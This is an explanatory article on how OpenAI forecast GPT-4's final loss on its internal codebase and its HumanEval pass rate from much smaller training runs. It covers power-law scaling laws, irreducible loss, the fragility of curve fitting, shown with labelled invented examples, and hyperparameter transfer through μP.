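# Predicting GPT-4's performance from much smaller training runs

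## What OpenAI claimed, and the ideas behind it

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI claimed that it had forecast two measures of the model's performance by extrapolating from models trained with far less computation. The first was GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, on a body of OpenAI's own code. OpenAI forecast this from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4. The second was how often GPT-4's programs would pass their tests on part of HumanEval, a coding benchmark, which OpenAI forecast from models trained with 1,000 times less computation. OpenAI reported that both forecasts were accurate. On its launch page, *GPT-4*, the company described GPT-4 as its first large model whose training performance it had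 been able to predict in advance.

The forecasts relied on a few basic ideas about how language models learn, and on a line of research that had begun about five years earlier.

### Loss, compute and held-out data

OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, where tokens are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After each batch of predictions, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the tokens that came next in the text. This stage is called pretraining. OpenAI later gave GPT-4 further training on human feedback, which is a form of post-training, but the loss forecast covers only pretraining.

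Loss measures how wrong the model's guesses are. For each token, the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one in two, and 2.30 if it was one in ten. The loss, also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, is the average penalty over many tokens.

Small differences in this number can go with large differences in what a model can do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 OpenAI essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki put GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation dataset and GPT-4 at about 0.91. If those are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and GPT-4 about 40%. The two scores differ by about 8%, so a forecast with an error that large could not have distinguished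 the models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for Transformers, the type of neural network GPT-4 is: training takes about six operations per parameter for every training token. Running the model forward takes two of these, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so by this rule it took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about ten years for that, but under nine hours for a run with 10,000 times less compute.

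Researchers measure loss on held-out data, meaning text or code kept out of training, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens as a test set. For GPT-4, OpenAI used its internal codebase, which is unlikely to turn up in text from the internet because outsiders cannot read it. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that later model, quotes a discussion in which a speaker from OpenAI still regarded the codebase as the company's best held-out set.

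### Power laws and scaling laws

A power law is a relation in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor multiplies another by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls with compute in roughly this way, with an exponent of about 0.050, provided that the experimenter spends the compute well. Each tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, which is 0.89. Suppose that the smallest model in a series has a loss of 4.00:

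| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.57 |
| 100 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.83 |
| 10,000 | 2.52 |

The absolute gains shrink, from 0.43 at the first step to 0.31 at the last, but the ratio between neighbouring rows stays the same, so the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A laboratory could train the first three models cheaply, draw a line through their points and read off the loss at 10,000 before paying for that run. The slope has to be right, because with an exponent of 0.045 the predicted loss would be 2.64, an error of nearly 5%, which is more than half the relative gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

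A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's loss or score from its compute, size or data. These formulas are less settled than the word "law" suggests. In *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of such work, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) point out that the equation, training setup and optimisation method vary from study to study, and that each of these choices may change the fitted result. It is also unclear why cross-entropy should fall as a power law at all, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025). In 2023, OpenAI wrote cautiously that the loss of "properly-trained" models "is thought to be" well approximated by power laws in compute.

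### The papers that made the claim plausible

Theorists had derived power-law learning curves for decades, usually with exponents of −0.5 or −1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured the curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. Working at Baidu, the Chinese search company, they shuffled a training set and divided it into portions, each about twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They searched for the best model size for each portion and scored every model on the same validation set, which shared no data with the portions. The experiments took roughly 50 years of GPU time.

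"Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically" found power laws in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, but the exponents mostly lay between −0.07 and −0.35, much closer to zero than theorists had predicted. In German-to-English translation the exponent was about −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8%, whereas an exponent of −0.5 would have cut it by 29%. No theory predicted the measured exponents, so researchers had to train a series of models to find the exponent for a given task, which is essentially what OpenAI later did for GPT-4.

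In the Baidu study, better architectures lowered the whole error curve without changing its slope. The power law held only in the middle of the range. With too little data, the models did hardly better than guessing, so small runs can be too small to reveal the trend. With enough data, Hestness and colleagues expected the error to level off at a floor, which would end the trend.

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, applied the method to Transformer language models and also measured the effect of compute. Their models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and their datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. Loss followed a power law in model size, in data and in compute, as long as neither of the other two was limiting performance, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss depended little on the network's shape, changing only slightly when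 the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. The researchers saw no sign of the trends bending at the upper end, though they noted that the curves must flatten before loss reaches zero.

GPT-3 then tested the compute trend at a much larger scale, with more than a hundred times as many parameters as the largest model in Kaplan's study. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) lists the compute exponent for the GPT-3 family as 0.048, close to the earlier 0.050. The comparison is loose because the data and setup were not identical.

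Henighan and colleagues, also at OpenAI, mainly tested whether the pattern was specific to language. They trained Transformers on images, video, paired images and text, and mathematics problems, and found smooth trends in all of them. They also added a constant to the formula, called the irreducible loss, for the part of the data that no model could predict, however large. For example, even a reader who knows English perfectly cannot be sure which of several good words an author chose next. The irreducible loss was clearly visible in the results for small images but not for language, where the researchers could not estimate it meaningfully even with the largest GPT-3 models. OpenAI nevertheless used this form, a power law plus a constant, to forecast GPT-4's loss.

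Kaplan and colleagues had used their formulas to recommend putting most additional compute into bigger models. With ten times the compute, the model should be 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues corrected this advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models at DeepMind and found by three separate methods that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly a factor of 3.2 each for ten times the compute.

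They then tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher and GPT-3 across a large range of tasks. It had 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two.

Part of the fault lay in how Kaplan's team had trained the small models. They used the same training length and the same learning-rate schedule, which sets how the parameter adjustments shrink during training, for every model. Midway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule ended there. Training on less data therefore looked worse than it was, which helped lead the team to favour larger models. Many of the models also had under 100 million parameters, too few to show a slight curve in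 the trend that Hoffmann and colleagues later found. Large laboratories had meanwhile followed the advice to favour size, training GPT-3, Gopher and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG each on about 300 billion tokens or fewer.

The episode gives anyone forecasting a large run reasons for both confidence and caution. The power-law form held, and so did a recommendation based on runs that used far less compute. In one of the three methods, the largest budget was 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, nearly 200 times smaller than Gopher's. But a line that closely fit badly chosen small runs had misled well-funded teams for two years. OpenAI's 2023 claim was also bolder than DeepMind's test. Chinchilla confirmed which of two ways of allocating a compute budget was better, while OpenAI said it had predicted the loss itself from runs with up to 10,000 times less compute.

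### Why OpenAI wanted a forecast

The main reason the report gives for predicting performance from smaller runs is that extensive model-specific tuning is not feasible for a run as large as GPT-4's. Engineers can try a dozen learning rates on a small model and keep the best, but Hoffmann and colleagues had already noted that a laboratory can typically train its largest models only once. The solution is to tune small models instead, using software and optimisation methods that behave the same way at every scale. OpenAI spent two years rebuilding its training systems for this purpose and designed a supercomputer with Microsoft's Azure. A year before GPT-4's release, it used GPT-3.5 as a first test run and found some bugs.

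A loss forecast helps engineers check whether a large training run worked as it should. Without one, they can see the loss falling but have little to tell them whether it is falling far enough. A subtle bug might make the result a few percent worse and go unnoticed. If the final loss matches the forecast from the small runs, scaling up probably introduced no such problem. OpenAI gave a similar reason for testing its predictions against the final run, which was to increase confidence in the training.

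The other reason is safety. OpenAI argued that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training it can improve decisions about alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend), safety and deployment. Loss is not much help here, because nobody can work out from a figure such as 0.91 whether a model can write working malware. OpenAI therefore presented the HumanEval pass rate as a more interpretable measure, and as a start. On the launch page it called predicting future capabilities an important part of safety that gets far less attention than it deserves, and in the report it said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before future large runs began. In 2023 the engineering case was better supported than the safety case, which needs forecasts of many abilities, including dangerous ones. OpenAI had shown a forecast for one coding benchmark and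 conceded that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

### What the report left out

OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer that it pretrained on public and licensed data and then trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The report gives no further details of the architecture, including the model's size, or of the hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. OpenAI said it withheld these details because of competition and the safety implications of large models. It planned to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of openness.

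Some computer scientists joked that OpenAI should change its name because of its secrecy. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told *Fortune* that the secrecy was mainly meant to keep rivals from quickly copying the work, and that safety would become a more important reason as models grew more capable (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*).

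OpenAI also withheld details of the forecasts, so outsiders cannot rerun them. Its plots of the forecasts give compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so they show how much less compute the smaller runs used, but not the absolute amount for any run.

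## How GPT-4's final loss was forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss by fitting a curve to the results of small training runs and then extending it. The curve had the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is a model's final loss and C is its training compute. The other three letters are constants, which the engineers estimate from the small runs. The constant c is the irreducible loss, the floor that more compute does not lower. The term aC^b is the rest of the loss. It shrinks as compute grows, so b is a negative number. OpenAI expressed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, which makes C equal to 1 for GPT-4 itself. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the forecast for GPT-4 is simply a + c.

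### From small runs to a prediction

The engineers trained a series of small models with the same methodology as GPT-4, which includes choosing settings such as the learning rate to suit each model's size. They plotted each finished run as one point on a graph, showing the compute it used and its final loss on OpenAI's internal codebase. Only final losses were suitable, because using losses from the middle of a run had contributed to the mistaken conclusions Kaplan's team reached in 2020.

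The next step was to find the values of a, b and c that bring the curve closest to the points. OpenAI does not describe how it did this, but *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A program starts from guessed values and adjusts them until no small change improves the match. Because this search can get stuck on a poor solution, researchers repeat it from a grid of different guesses and keep the best result. They usually compare the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses, and score each mismatch with the Huber function. This function squares small errors but grows only in proportion to large ones, which limits how far one odd run can pull the curve.

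Once they had the constants, the engineers could calculate the curve's value at C = 1. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started and reported that it used no partial results from the run. Partial results would have made the prediction much easier. Loss falls fairly steadily during training, so someone who had watched the first third of the run could have extended GPT-4's own curve instead of extrapolating from models trained with thousands of times less compute.

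OpenAI reported that the fitted law had predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy". It plotted the result, but the text does not give the predicted loss, the measured loss or any of the three constants.

### Why OpenAI measured loss on its own code

OpenAI chose loss because it is less noisy than other measures across models trained with very different amounts of compute. A benchmark score can be zero for every small model and rise only for larger ones, which leaves no trend to fit. Loss avoids this problem because even a very weak model assigns some probability to the correct token. When there are only a few points to fit, each must also lie close to the trend, because noise in any of them will distort the curve.

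The codebase was convenient, large and not in the training set. Its size makes the measured loss less noisy, because the loss is averaged over more tokens. Keeping the test data out of training is especially important for an extrapolation, because larger models tend to memorise more of what they see. If some of the code had leaked into the training data, GPT-4 would have benefited more than the small models, and its loss could have fallen below the curve because of memorisation rather than its ability to predict new code.

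The constants were fitted to loss on one company's code, and ordinary prose would have its own values, including its own irreducible loss. A correct forecast on the codebase is therefore evidence that training went as planned, but it does not give GPT-4's loss on other kinds of text.

### What "at most 10,000x less compute" means

OpenAI wrote that the small models in the loss forecast used "at most 10,000x less compute than GPT-4", which can be read in two ways. Literally, it means that the smallest run used one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the others used more, perhaps much more. Read loosely, it could mean that the largest of the small runs used one ten-thousandth and the others used less. The second would be more impressive, because every run behind the forecast would then have used at least 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4.

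According to the abstract, the models behind the predictions were trained with "no more than 1/1,000th the compute of GPT-4". This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish whether the largest runs in the loss forecast used a thousandth of GPT-4's compute or, for example, a ten-thousandth.

The wording of the coding forecast helps to settle this. OpenAI wrote that it used models trained with "at most 1,000× less compute", which must mean that each small run used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. If it meant at least a thousandth, every run would have used exactly a thousandth, because none used more than that according to the abstract. Nobody can fit a trend in compute to runs that all used the same amount. It is reasonable to read the matching sentence about loss in the same way.

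OpenAI's plot of the loss forecast supports this reading. Its compute axis extends down to about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute, and some of the small models used far less than a ten-thousandth, which the literal reading would rule out. The report also refers to smaller models with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. That range probably combines the two forecasts, with the largest small run using about a thousandth of GPT-4's compute in the coding forecast and about a ten-thousandth in the loss forecast.

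### Why the formula needs a floor

In information theory, the floor is the entropy of the text, which is how unpredictable the next token is, on average, given everything before it. *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains that cross-entropy loss is the sum of this entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Better training can shrink the divergence towards zero, but it cannot reduce the entropy. If a programmer is equally likely to name a variable "total" or "sum", and each name is a single token, even a perfect model has an average loss of 0.69 at that point.

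Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true curve is L = 0.25·C^(−0.1) + 1, with GPT-4's compute set to 1. A forecaster who ignores the floor of 1 measures the loss at C = 10⁻⁶ and C = 10⁻⁴, then fits a power law without a floor to the two points, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes.

| Compute (GPT-4 = 1) | True loss (invented) | Power law without a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.00 | 2.00 |
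| 10⁻⁵ | 1.79 | 1.80 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 10⁻³ | 1.50 | 1.47 |
| 10⁻² | 1.40 | 1.33 |
| 10⁻¹ | 1.31 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.08 |

Between the two measured points, the line and the true curve differ by at most about half a percent, so a third small run at 10⁻⁵ could easily fail to reveal the problem. At GPT-4's scale, the line is 13% too low. An engineer who trusted the line would expect a final loss of 1.08, get 1.25, and start looking for a bug even though nothing had gone wrong in the run.

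The fitted exponent is also wrong. It is about −0.044 instead of the true −0.1, because the line has to fall more slowly to account for the floor. According to *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, early scaling-law fits also implicitly set the floor to zero, which biased their estimates of the exponent.

A correct floor also makes a forecast less sensitive to other mistakes. Suppose the forecaster knows that c is 1 and has the right loss at 10⁻⁴, but takes the exponent to be −0.095 instead of −0.1. The forecast for GPT-4 is then 1.26, an error of under 1%. In the earlier example without a floor, the same mistake of 0.005 led to an error of nearly 5%, because the forecaster was extrapolating the whole loss and not just the part above 1.

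### Why small runs reveal little about the floor

In real life the forecaster does not know c and has to estimate it from the same few points as the other constants. Three runs are enough in principle. If their compute is evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, the parts of their losses above the floor form a geometric sequence, so that

(L₂ − c)² = (L₁ − c)(L₃ − c)

and therefore

c = (L₁L₃ − L₂²) / (L₁ + L₃ − 2L₂).

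For the invented losses at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, the top of this fraction is 3.248 − 3.206 and the bottom is 3.623 − 3.581. Both come to 0.042, which gives the correct floor of 1. But each is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a tiny error in a measured loss can change the answer a lot. If the middle loss is measured 0.3% too high, at 1.796 instead of 1.791, the top falls to 0.023 and the bottom to 0.031, and the estimated floor drops to 0.73.

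How much this harms the forecast depends on where the small runs lie. The next table shows the same calculation for three sets of runs on the same invented curve, with a 0.3% error in either direction in the middle run.

| Compute of the three small runs | Estimated floor (true value 1.00) | Forecast for GPT-4 (true value 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 to 1.16 | 1.18 to 1.31 |
| 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ | 0.74 to 1.14 | 1.21 to 1.29 |
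| 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻⁷, 10⁻⁴ | 0.97 to 1.03 | 1.24 to 1.26 |

The forecast varies much less than the estimate of the floor. When the fit puts the floor too low, it also makes the curve flatter, and the two errors partly cancel at GPT-4's scale. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) says more generally that estimating the floor adds uncertainty linked to the uncertainty in the other two constants. A good forecast of GPT-4's loss therefore does not imply a good estimate of where the loss would eventually stop falling.

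In this example, moving all three runs ten times closer to GPT-4 helps only a little. Spreading them over six orders of magnitude helps much more, even though the largest run is no closer to GPT-4 than before. The very small models in OpenAI's plot are therefore useful, although they are too weak to show the floor directly. They show how steeply the loss above the floor falls, and so how much of the loss at larger scales must be floor.

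The benefit depends on the same formula holding for even the smallest runs. Hestness and colleagues found that the formula fails when models have too little data to do much better than guess, so a forecaster who includes runs that are too small may fit the wrong curve more precisely.

The same problem has occurred with real data. Henighan and colleagues could not estimate the floor for language even with the largest GPT-3 models. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Small-Scale Experiments* that extrapolating the loss from small models compounds small errors. The floor may have been easier to find for code, but outsiders cannot tell because the value of c is unpublished.

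### How different fits can match the same runs

Researchers often study these errors with invented data, because they can compare a fit with the true curve. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) includes a toy simulation in its discussion of how difficult fitting is in practice. Mlodozeniec and Frei constructed artificial training runs for which two curves fit almost equally well, with fitting errors within 1% of the best possible. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the training range, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 74.6.

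They then examined four sets of real training runs from earlier papers, including runs from Meta's Llama 3 project. For each set they ran the usual fitting procedure and searched for other curves that matched the data at least as well as the one it returned. At 300 times the largest training budget, the most optimistic and most pessimistic of these curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted for a given loss. Part of this spread arose because the usual procedure missed the best fit, leaving a fitting error 2% to 180% above the minimum, depending on the dataset. But the artificial example shows that a better search would not remove the problem, since both of its curves were already almost optimal.

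The corresponding errors in loss are much smaller than those factors suggest. On the invented curve from the worked example, reaching a loss 5% below GPT-4's would take about 18 times more compute, because the curve is nearly flat there. Factors of 14 and 146 correspond to differences in loss of roughly 5% and 8%, which are still large when checking whether a run has gone wrong. Mlodozeniec and Frei also fitted a formula with five constants, which treats model size and data separately, while OpenAI's has three. Fewer constants generally leave less room for disagreement, but OpenAI extended its curve over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, more than thirty times the increase they covered.

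Their remedy is to report a range of predictions instead of a single curve. They developed an algorithm that divides the possible values of the constants into regions, calculates the smallest fitting error each region could contain, and discards any region where that error is too far above the error of the best fit so far. The remaining regions include every curve that fits nearly as well as the best one, and the spread of those curves' predictions is the range. OpenAI did not give a range in 2023.

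Hoffmann and colleagues, whose Chinchilla work corrected Kaplan's advice, used three methods to estimate how a model's size should grow with its data. The third fitted a formula for the loss, with a floor, a term for model size and a term for data. Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from the paper's published graphics and repeated the fit. They found that the published formula did not match the reconstructed data, that it disagreed with the paper's first two methods, and that its confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. The last finding is perhaps the most relevant to forecasting, because anyone who relied on those intervals would have been far too sure of predictions made with the formula.

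### Errors that more data would not fix

The errors described so far come from having too few points or too much noise. A fitting method can also give wrong answers when the data are perfect. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* for the second of the three Chinchilla methods, which Meta, DeepSeek and other laboratories have also used. In this method, researchers fix a compute budget and train models of several sizes with it. A model that is too small or too large for the budget has a higher loss, so the losses form a U when plotted against model size. The researchers fit a parabola to the U, take its lowest point as the best model size, and repeat the process for other budgets.

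A parabola is symmetric, but the true U-shaped curve usually is not, so the parabola's lowest point is slightly to one side of the real optimum. Open Athena's *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, a companion page to the paper, reports the error for noise-free data generated from the Chinchilla formula. With compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP and models from an eighth to eight times the best size, the method gave an optimum of 3.92 trillion training tokens for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3% below the correct value of 4.04 trillion. For a more lopsided curve and a wider range of sizes, the error reached 23%.

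Errors with real data can be larger. When Czech and colleagues applied the method to Meta's published data for Llama 3, it overestimated the best number of training tokens by about 60% relative to a direct fit of the full formula. They calculated that this error would waste 6.5% of the compute in a run at the scale of the largest Llama 3 model, or about $1.4 million (90% interval $412,000 to $2.9 million).

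These results concern how to divide a budget between model size and data, so they do not show that OpenAI's loss forecast was biased. But the distinction they illustrate between constant and growing errors applies to any extrapolation. Open Athena found that when the researchers centred their trial sizes on a value that was wrong by the same factor at every budget, the trend shifted but its slope remained correct. When the mistake grew with the budget, the slope changed too, and an error in slope makes the forecast less accurate the further the line extends.

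Poor tuning is a likely source of errors that change with scale. Lourie and colleagues trained models of different sizes with many random combinations of settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for that size, compared with 28.1% at 134 million parameters. A team that tries the same few settings at every size will therefore tend to leave its smallest models furthest from their best performance. These models' losses will be too high, which makes the early part of the curve look too steep and can make the forecast for the large model too optimistic.

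The same study measured how many combinations of settings must be tried at each model size to avoid this. The researchers estimated scaling laws from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. With four combinations per size, no law was visible. With 64, a law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. OpenAI had built its training methods to behave predictably across scales, which should have reduced the need to try many combinations, but it did not publish how well it had tuned the small models.

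### How accurate such forecasts usually are

Some error is unavoidable, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting point end with slightly different losses. *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports on a team that compared many scaling laws' predictions with the measured losses of large models. The team found that an error of about 4% is close to the best one could expect, and that predictions with errors of up to 20% can still help developers make decisions.

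An error of 4% may be acceptable when a developer is choosing between two very different designs. But OpenAI wanted to check that a single expensive run had worked, and a forecast that could be off by 4% might miss a bug that made the result a few percent worse. OpenAI's phrase "high accuracy" suggests that its forecast for the codebase was closer than that, but the phrase could describe an error of 0.5% or 3%.

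Li and colleagues surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude researchers can extrapolate a scaling law before it stops being accurate. Among the papers that reported how many data points they used for each fit, most used fewer than 50, and some used only four. Only 28 of the 51 papers described how they fitted their curves, and 19 provided their analysis code. OpenAI's report does not describe its fitting method or provide code.

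Forecasters can test a curve before they rely on it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* recommends repeating small runs with different random seeds and leaving some runs out of the fit. For example, a laboratory might fit its curve without the largest of the small models, then check whether the curve predicts that model's loss. If the measured losses drift steadily to one side of the curve as compute grows, the slope or the floor is probably wrong. Such a test covers perhaps one order of magnitude of compute, so it could not have guaranteed a forecast over four. OpenAI does not mention having run one, so GPT-4 itself is the only published test of the curve beyond the runs used to fit it.

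## Why small runs can stand in for a large one

The curve OpenAI fitted predicts loss from training compute alone. But two runs with the same compute can end with very different losses if one has a poor learning rate or too little data for the size of its model. The curve therefore holds only for runs that follow one recipe, in which the compute budget determines the model's size, the amount of data and every other setting that affects the loss.

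### One recipe at every size

Some parts of the recipe stay the same at every size, such as the proportions of web pages, books and code in the training data. Others, including the learning rate and the batch size, change with scale according to a rule. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size is the amount of text the model processes between updates.

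The ratio of training tokens to parameters shows why consistency matters. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained models with 11 million to 411 million parameters on 20 to 640 tokens per parameter. At each ratio, the part of the loss above the floor followed a power law in compute. The exponent was nearly the same every time, but each ratio had its own line, parallel to the others on a logarithmic plot. The researchers derived a formula with this property by assuming that loss falls equally fast with model size and with data:

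L(C, M) = E + (aM^α + bM^(−α))C^(−α)

Here M is the ratio of tokens to parameters, E is the irreducible loss, and a, b and α are fitted constants. The ratio appears only inside the brackets, so changing it raises or lowers the curve without altering its slope. If the ratio is k times too high or too low, the part of the loss above E is (k^α + k^(−α))/2 times its minimum. For example, if α is 0.15, the small runs have the best ratio, 20, and the large run has a ratio of 640, then the large run's loss above E is 14% higher than a forecast from the small runs. On the invented curve from the previous section, where GPT-4's loss is 1.25 and E is 1, the final loss would be nearly 3% above the forecast even if the training had gone perfectly.

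The data mix can have a similar effect. Gadre's team trained models on three web datasets, and the models trained on C4, one of the three, had the lowest loss on held-out C4 text. Developers who added more code to the mix just before the large run would probably get a lower loss on code than they had predicted from the small runs.

A badly tuned large run may not finish, and if it does, its loss ends above the curve fitted to smaller runs. In *Research without Re-search*, Yao and Wang (2023) copied a small model's best settings to larger models without adjusting them, and the larger models' training broke down, or diverged. In nanoLM, an expanded version of the same work, models with unadjusted settings had higher losses than properly adjusted models of the same width, and a power law fitted those losses poorly.

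A correct forecast is therefore also evidence that the engineering works, but it does not rule out a fault that affects runs of every size, because such a fault would also raise the small runs' losses and the curve fitted to them.

### How hyperparameter transfer works

Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that engineers choose before training. Their best values often depend on a model's width, the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a simple image classifier from 256 units to 8,192 and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The smallest model's best learning rate gave very bad results in the largest one, or made it diverge.

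A learning rate that suits a narrow model is too high for a wide one because each unit adds up signals from every unit in the layer before it. At the start of training, the weights (the parameters that multiply these signals) are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and a sum over n units grows only as √n. Starting weights with a typical size of 1/√n therefore keep the size of the sum constant as n grows. During training, the updates push many contributions in the same direction, so the change in the sum grows in proportion to n.

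*Tensor Programs V* illustrates this with a tiny network that has one input x, a hidden layer of n units and one output. Each unit has an input weight U and an output weight V, and the output is x times the sum of the products UV. In the standard setup, U has a typical size of 1 and V a typical size of 1/√n, so the output starts at about the size of x. One training step with a learning rate of 1 adds θU to each V and θV to each U, where θ is a number that depends on the training example. The new output contains the term

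θx · (sum of U² over all n units)

and because U² averages 1, the sum is about n. This part of the change is 16 times larger at a width of 4,096 than at a width of 256.

Maximal update parametrization, or μP, sets the starting weights and learning rates so that the change no longer depends on width. In the tiny network, V starts with a typical size of 1/n, and the learning rates are 1/n for V and n for U. The term above becomes θx · (1/n) · n, which is θx. The update to U contributes θx · n · (sum of V²), and because V² averages 1/n², this also comes to θx.

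μP has different rules for different layers because lowering a single learning rate would not suit the whole network. In a Transformer, the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent input tokens) change by the same amount at each step whatever the width, so a learning rate low enough to control the other layers would leave the embeddings learning almost nothing. The table shows the rules for a model made 16 times wider and trained with Adam, a widely used optimisation algorithm.

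| Weights | Variance of the starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input, including word embeddings | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | divided by 16 | divided by 16 |
| Output | divided by 256 | divided by 16 |

The standard setup leaves all the learning rates unchanged and divides the output variance by only 16. Hidden layers need a lower learning rate because Adam changes every weight by roughly the same amount, so a unit with 16 times as many inputs would otherwise change 16 times as much. μP also alters attention, the mechanism by which one token influences another. Each attention score is a sum of d products, which transformers normally divide by √d. μP divides it by d instead, because these products also stop cancelling once training is under way.

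With these rules, a network behaves more and more like an infinitely wide one as its width grows. The best learning rate soon stops changing with width, so engineers can find it on a narrow model and use the rules to calculate the values for a wide one. The loss at that learning rate keeps falling as width grows, so the wide model is still worth training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why the best settings converge so much sooner than the loss does.

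μP identifies good settings for a large model but does not predict its loss. As Yao and Wang point out, a scaling law has the opposite limitation, because it predicts the loss only if someone has found good settings at every size. They combined the two to make forecasts.

The theory behind μP covers only width, but experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that settings also transfer to deeper networks, larger batches and longer training if the small model is large enough (for example, a width of at least about 256). However, the best size for the starting weights did not transfer well between depths. The method also works poorly for settings that limit overfitting, such as weight decay, because their best values depend partly on the amount of data. *u-μP* (2024), which proposes a modified version of μP, lists further problems, including training setups in which transfer fails and apparent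 difficulties with low-precision arithmetic, which developers use to make large runs cheaper.

### The test on a GPT-3 model

Yang's team, which included researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI, tried the method on the version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They shrank its width from 4,096 to 256, which cut the number of parameters by a factor of 168, to about 40 million. They searched randomly for good settings on this small model, then used them to train the full-size one. The search took 7% as much compute as the full pretraining run. The resulting model outperformed the original and was comparable to the version with 13 billion parameters across the team's evaluations.

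For a closer comparison, the team retrained the 6.7-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's original settings. Its held-out loss was 2.03, which is 2.5% higher than the 1.98 of the model with transferred settings.

Some of the difference may have had other causes. The retrained model mistakenly used attention based on absolute instead of relative positions in the text. The run with transferred settings also diverged so often in 16-bit arithmetic that the team trained it in 32-bit, while the retrained model used 16-bit. The model with transferred settings was not better at everything. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it scored 74.7% when given several examples, compared with 77.1% for the retrained model.

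### Did OpenAI use this method for GPT-4?

OpenAI has not confirmed that it used μP for GPT-4. Its launch page does not name the method, and the technical report's abstract mentions only "optimization methods that behave predictably across a wide range of scales". The circumstantial evidence is fairly strong. *Tensor Programs V* came out a year before GPT-4, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki co-wrote it, and the quoted phrase describes what μP is for.

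But other methods also fit the description, such as finding the best learning rate and batch size at several small budgets and fitting a formula to the results. *ArchSpace* (2026) describes a scaling law that includes both settings and tests it on larger runs without changing the fitted constants. For at least one of its setups, the paper still recommends using the predicted settings only as the starting point for a search and choosing the final ones by measured loss. OpenAI could not tune GPT-4 extensively, so whatever rule it used had to be right without much correction.

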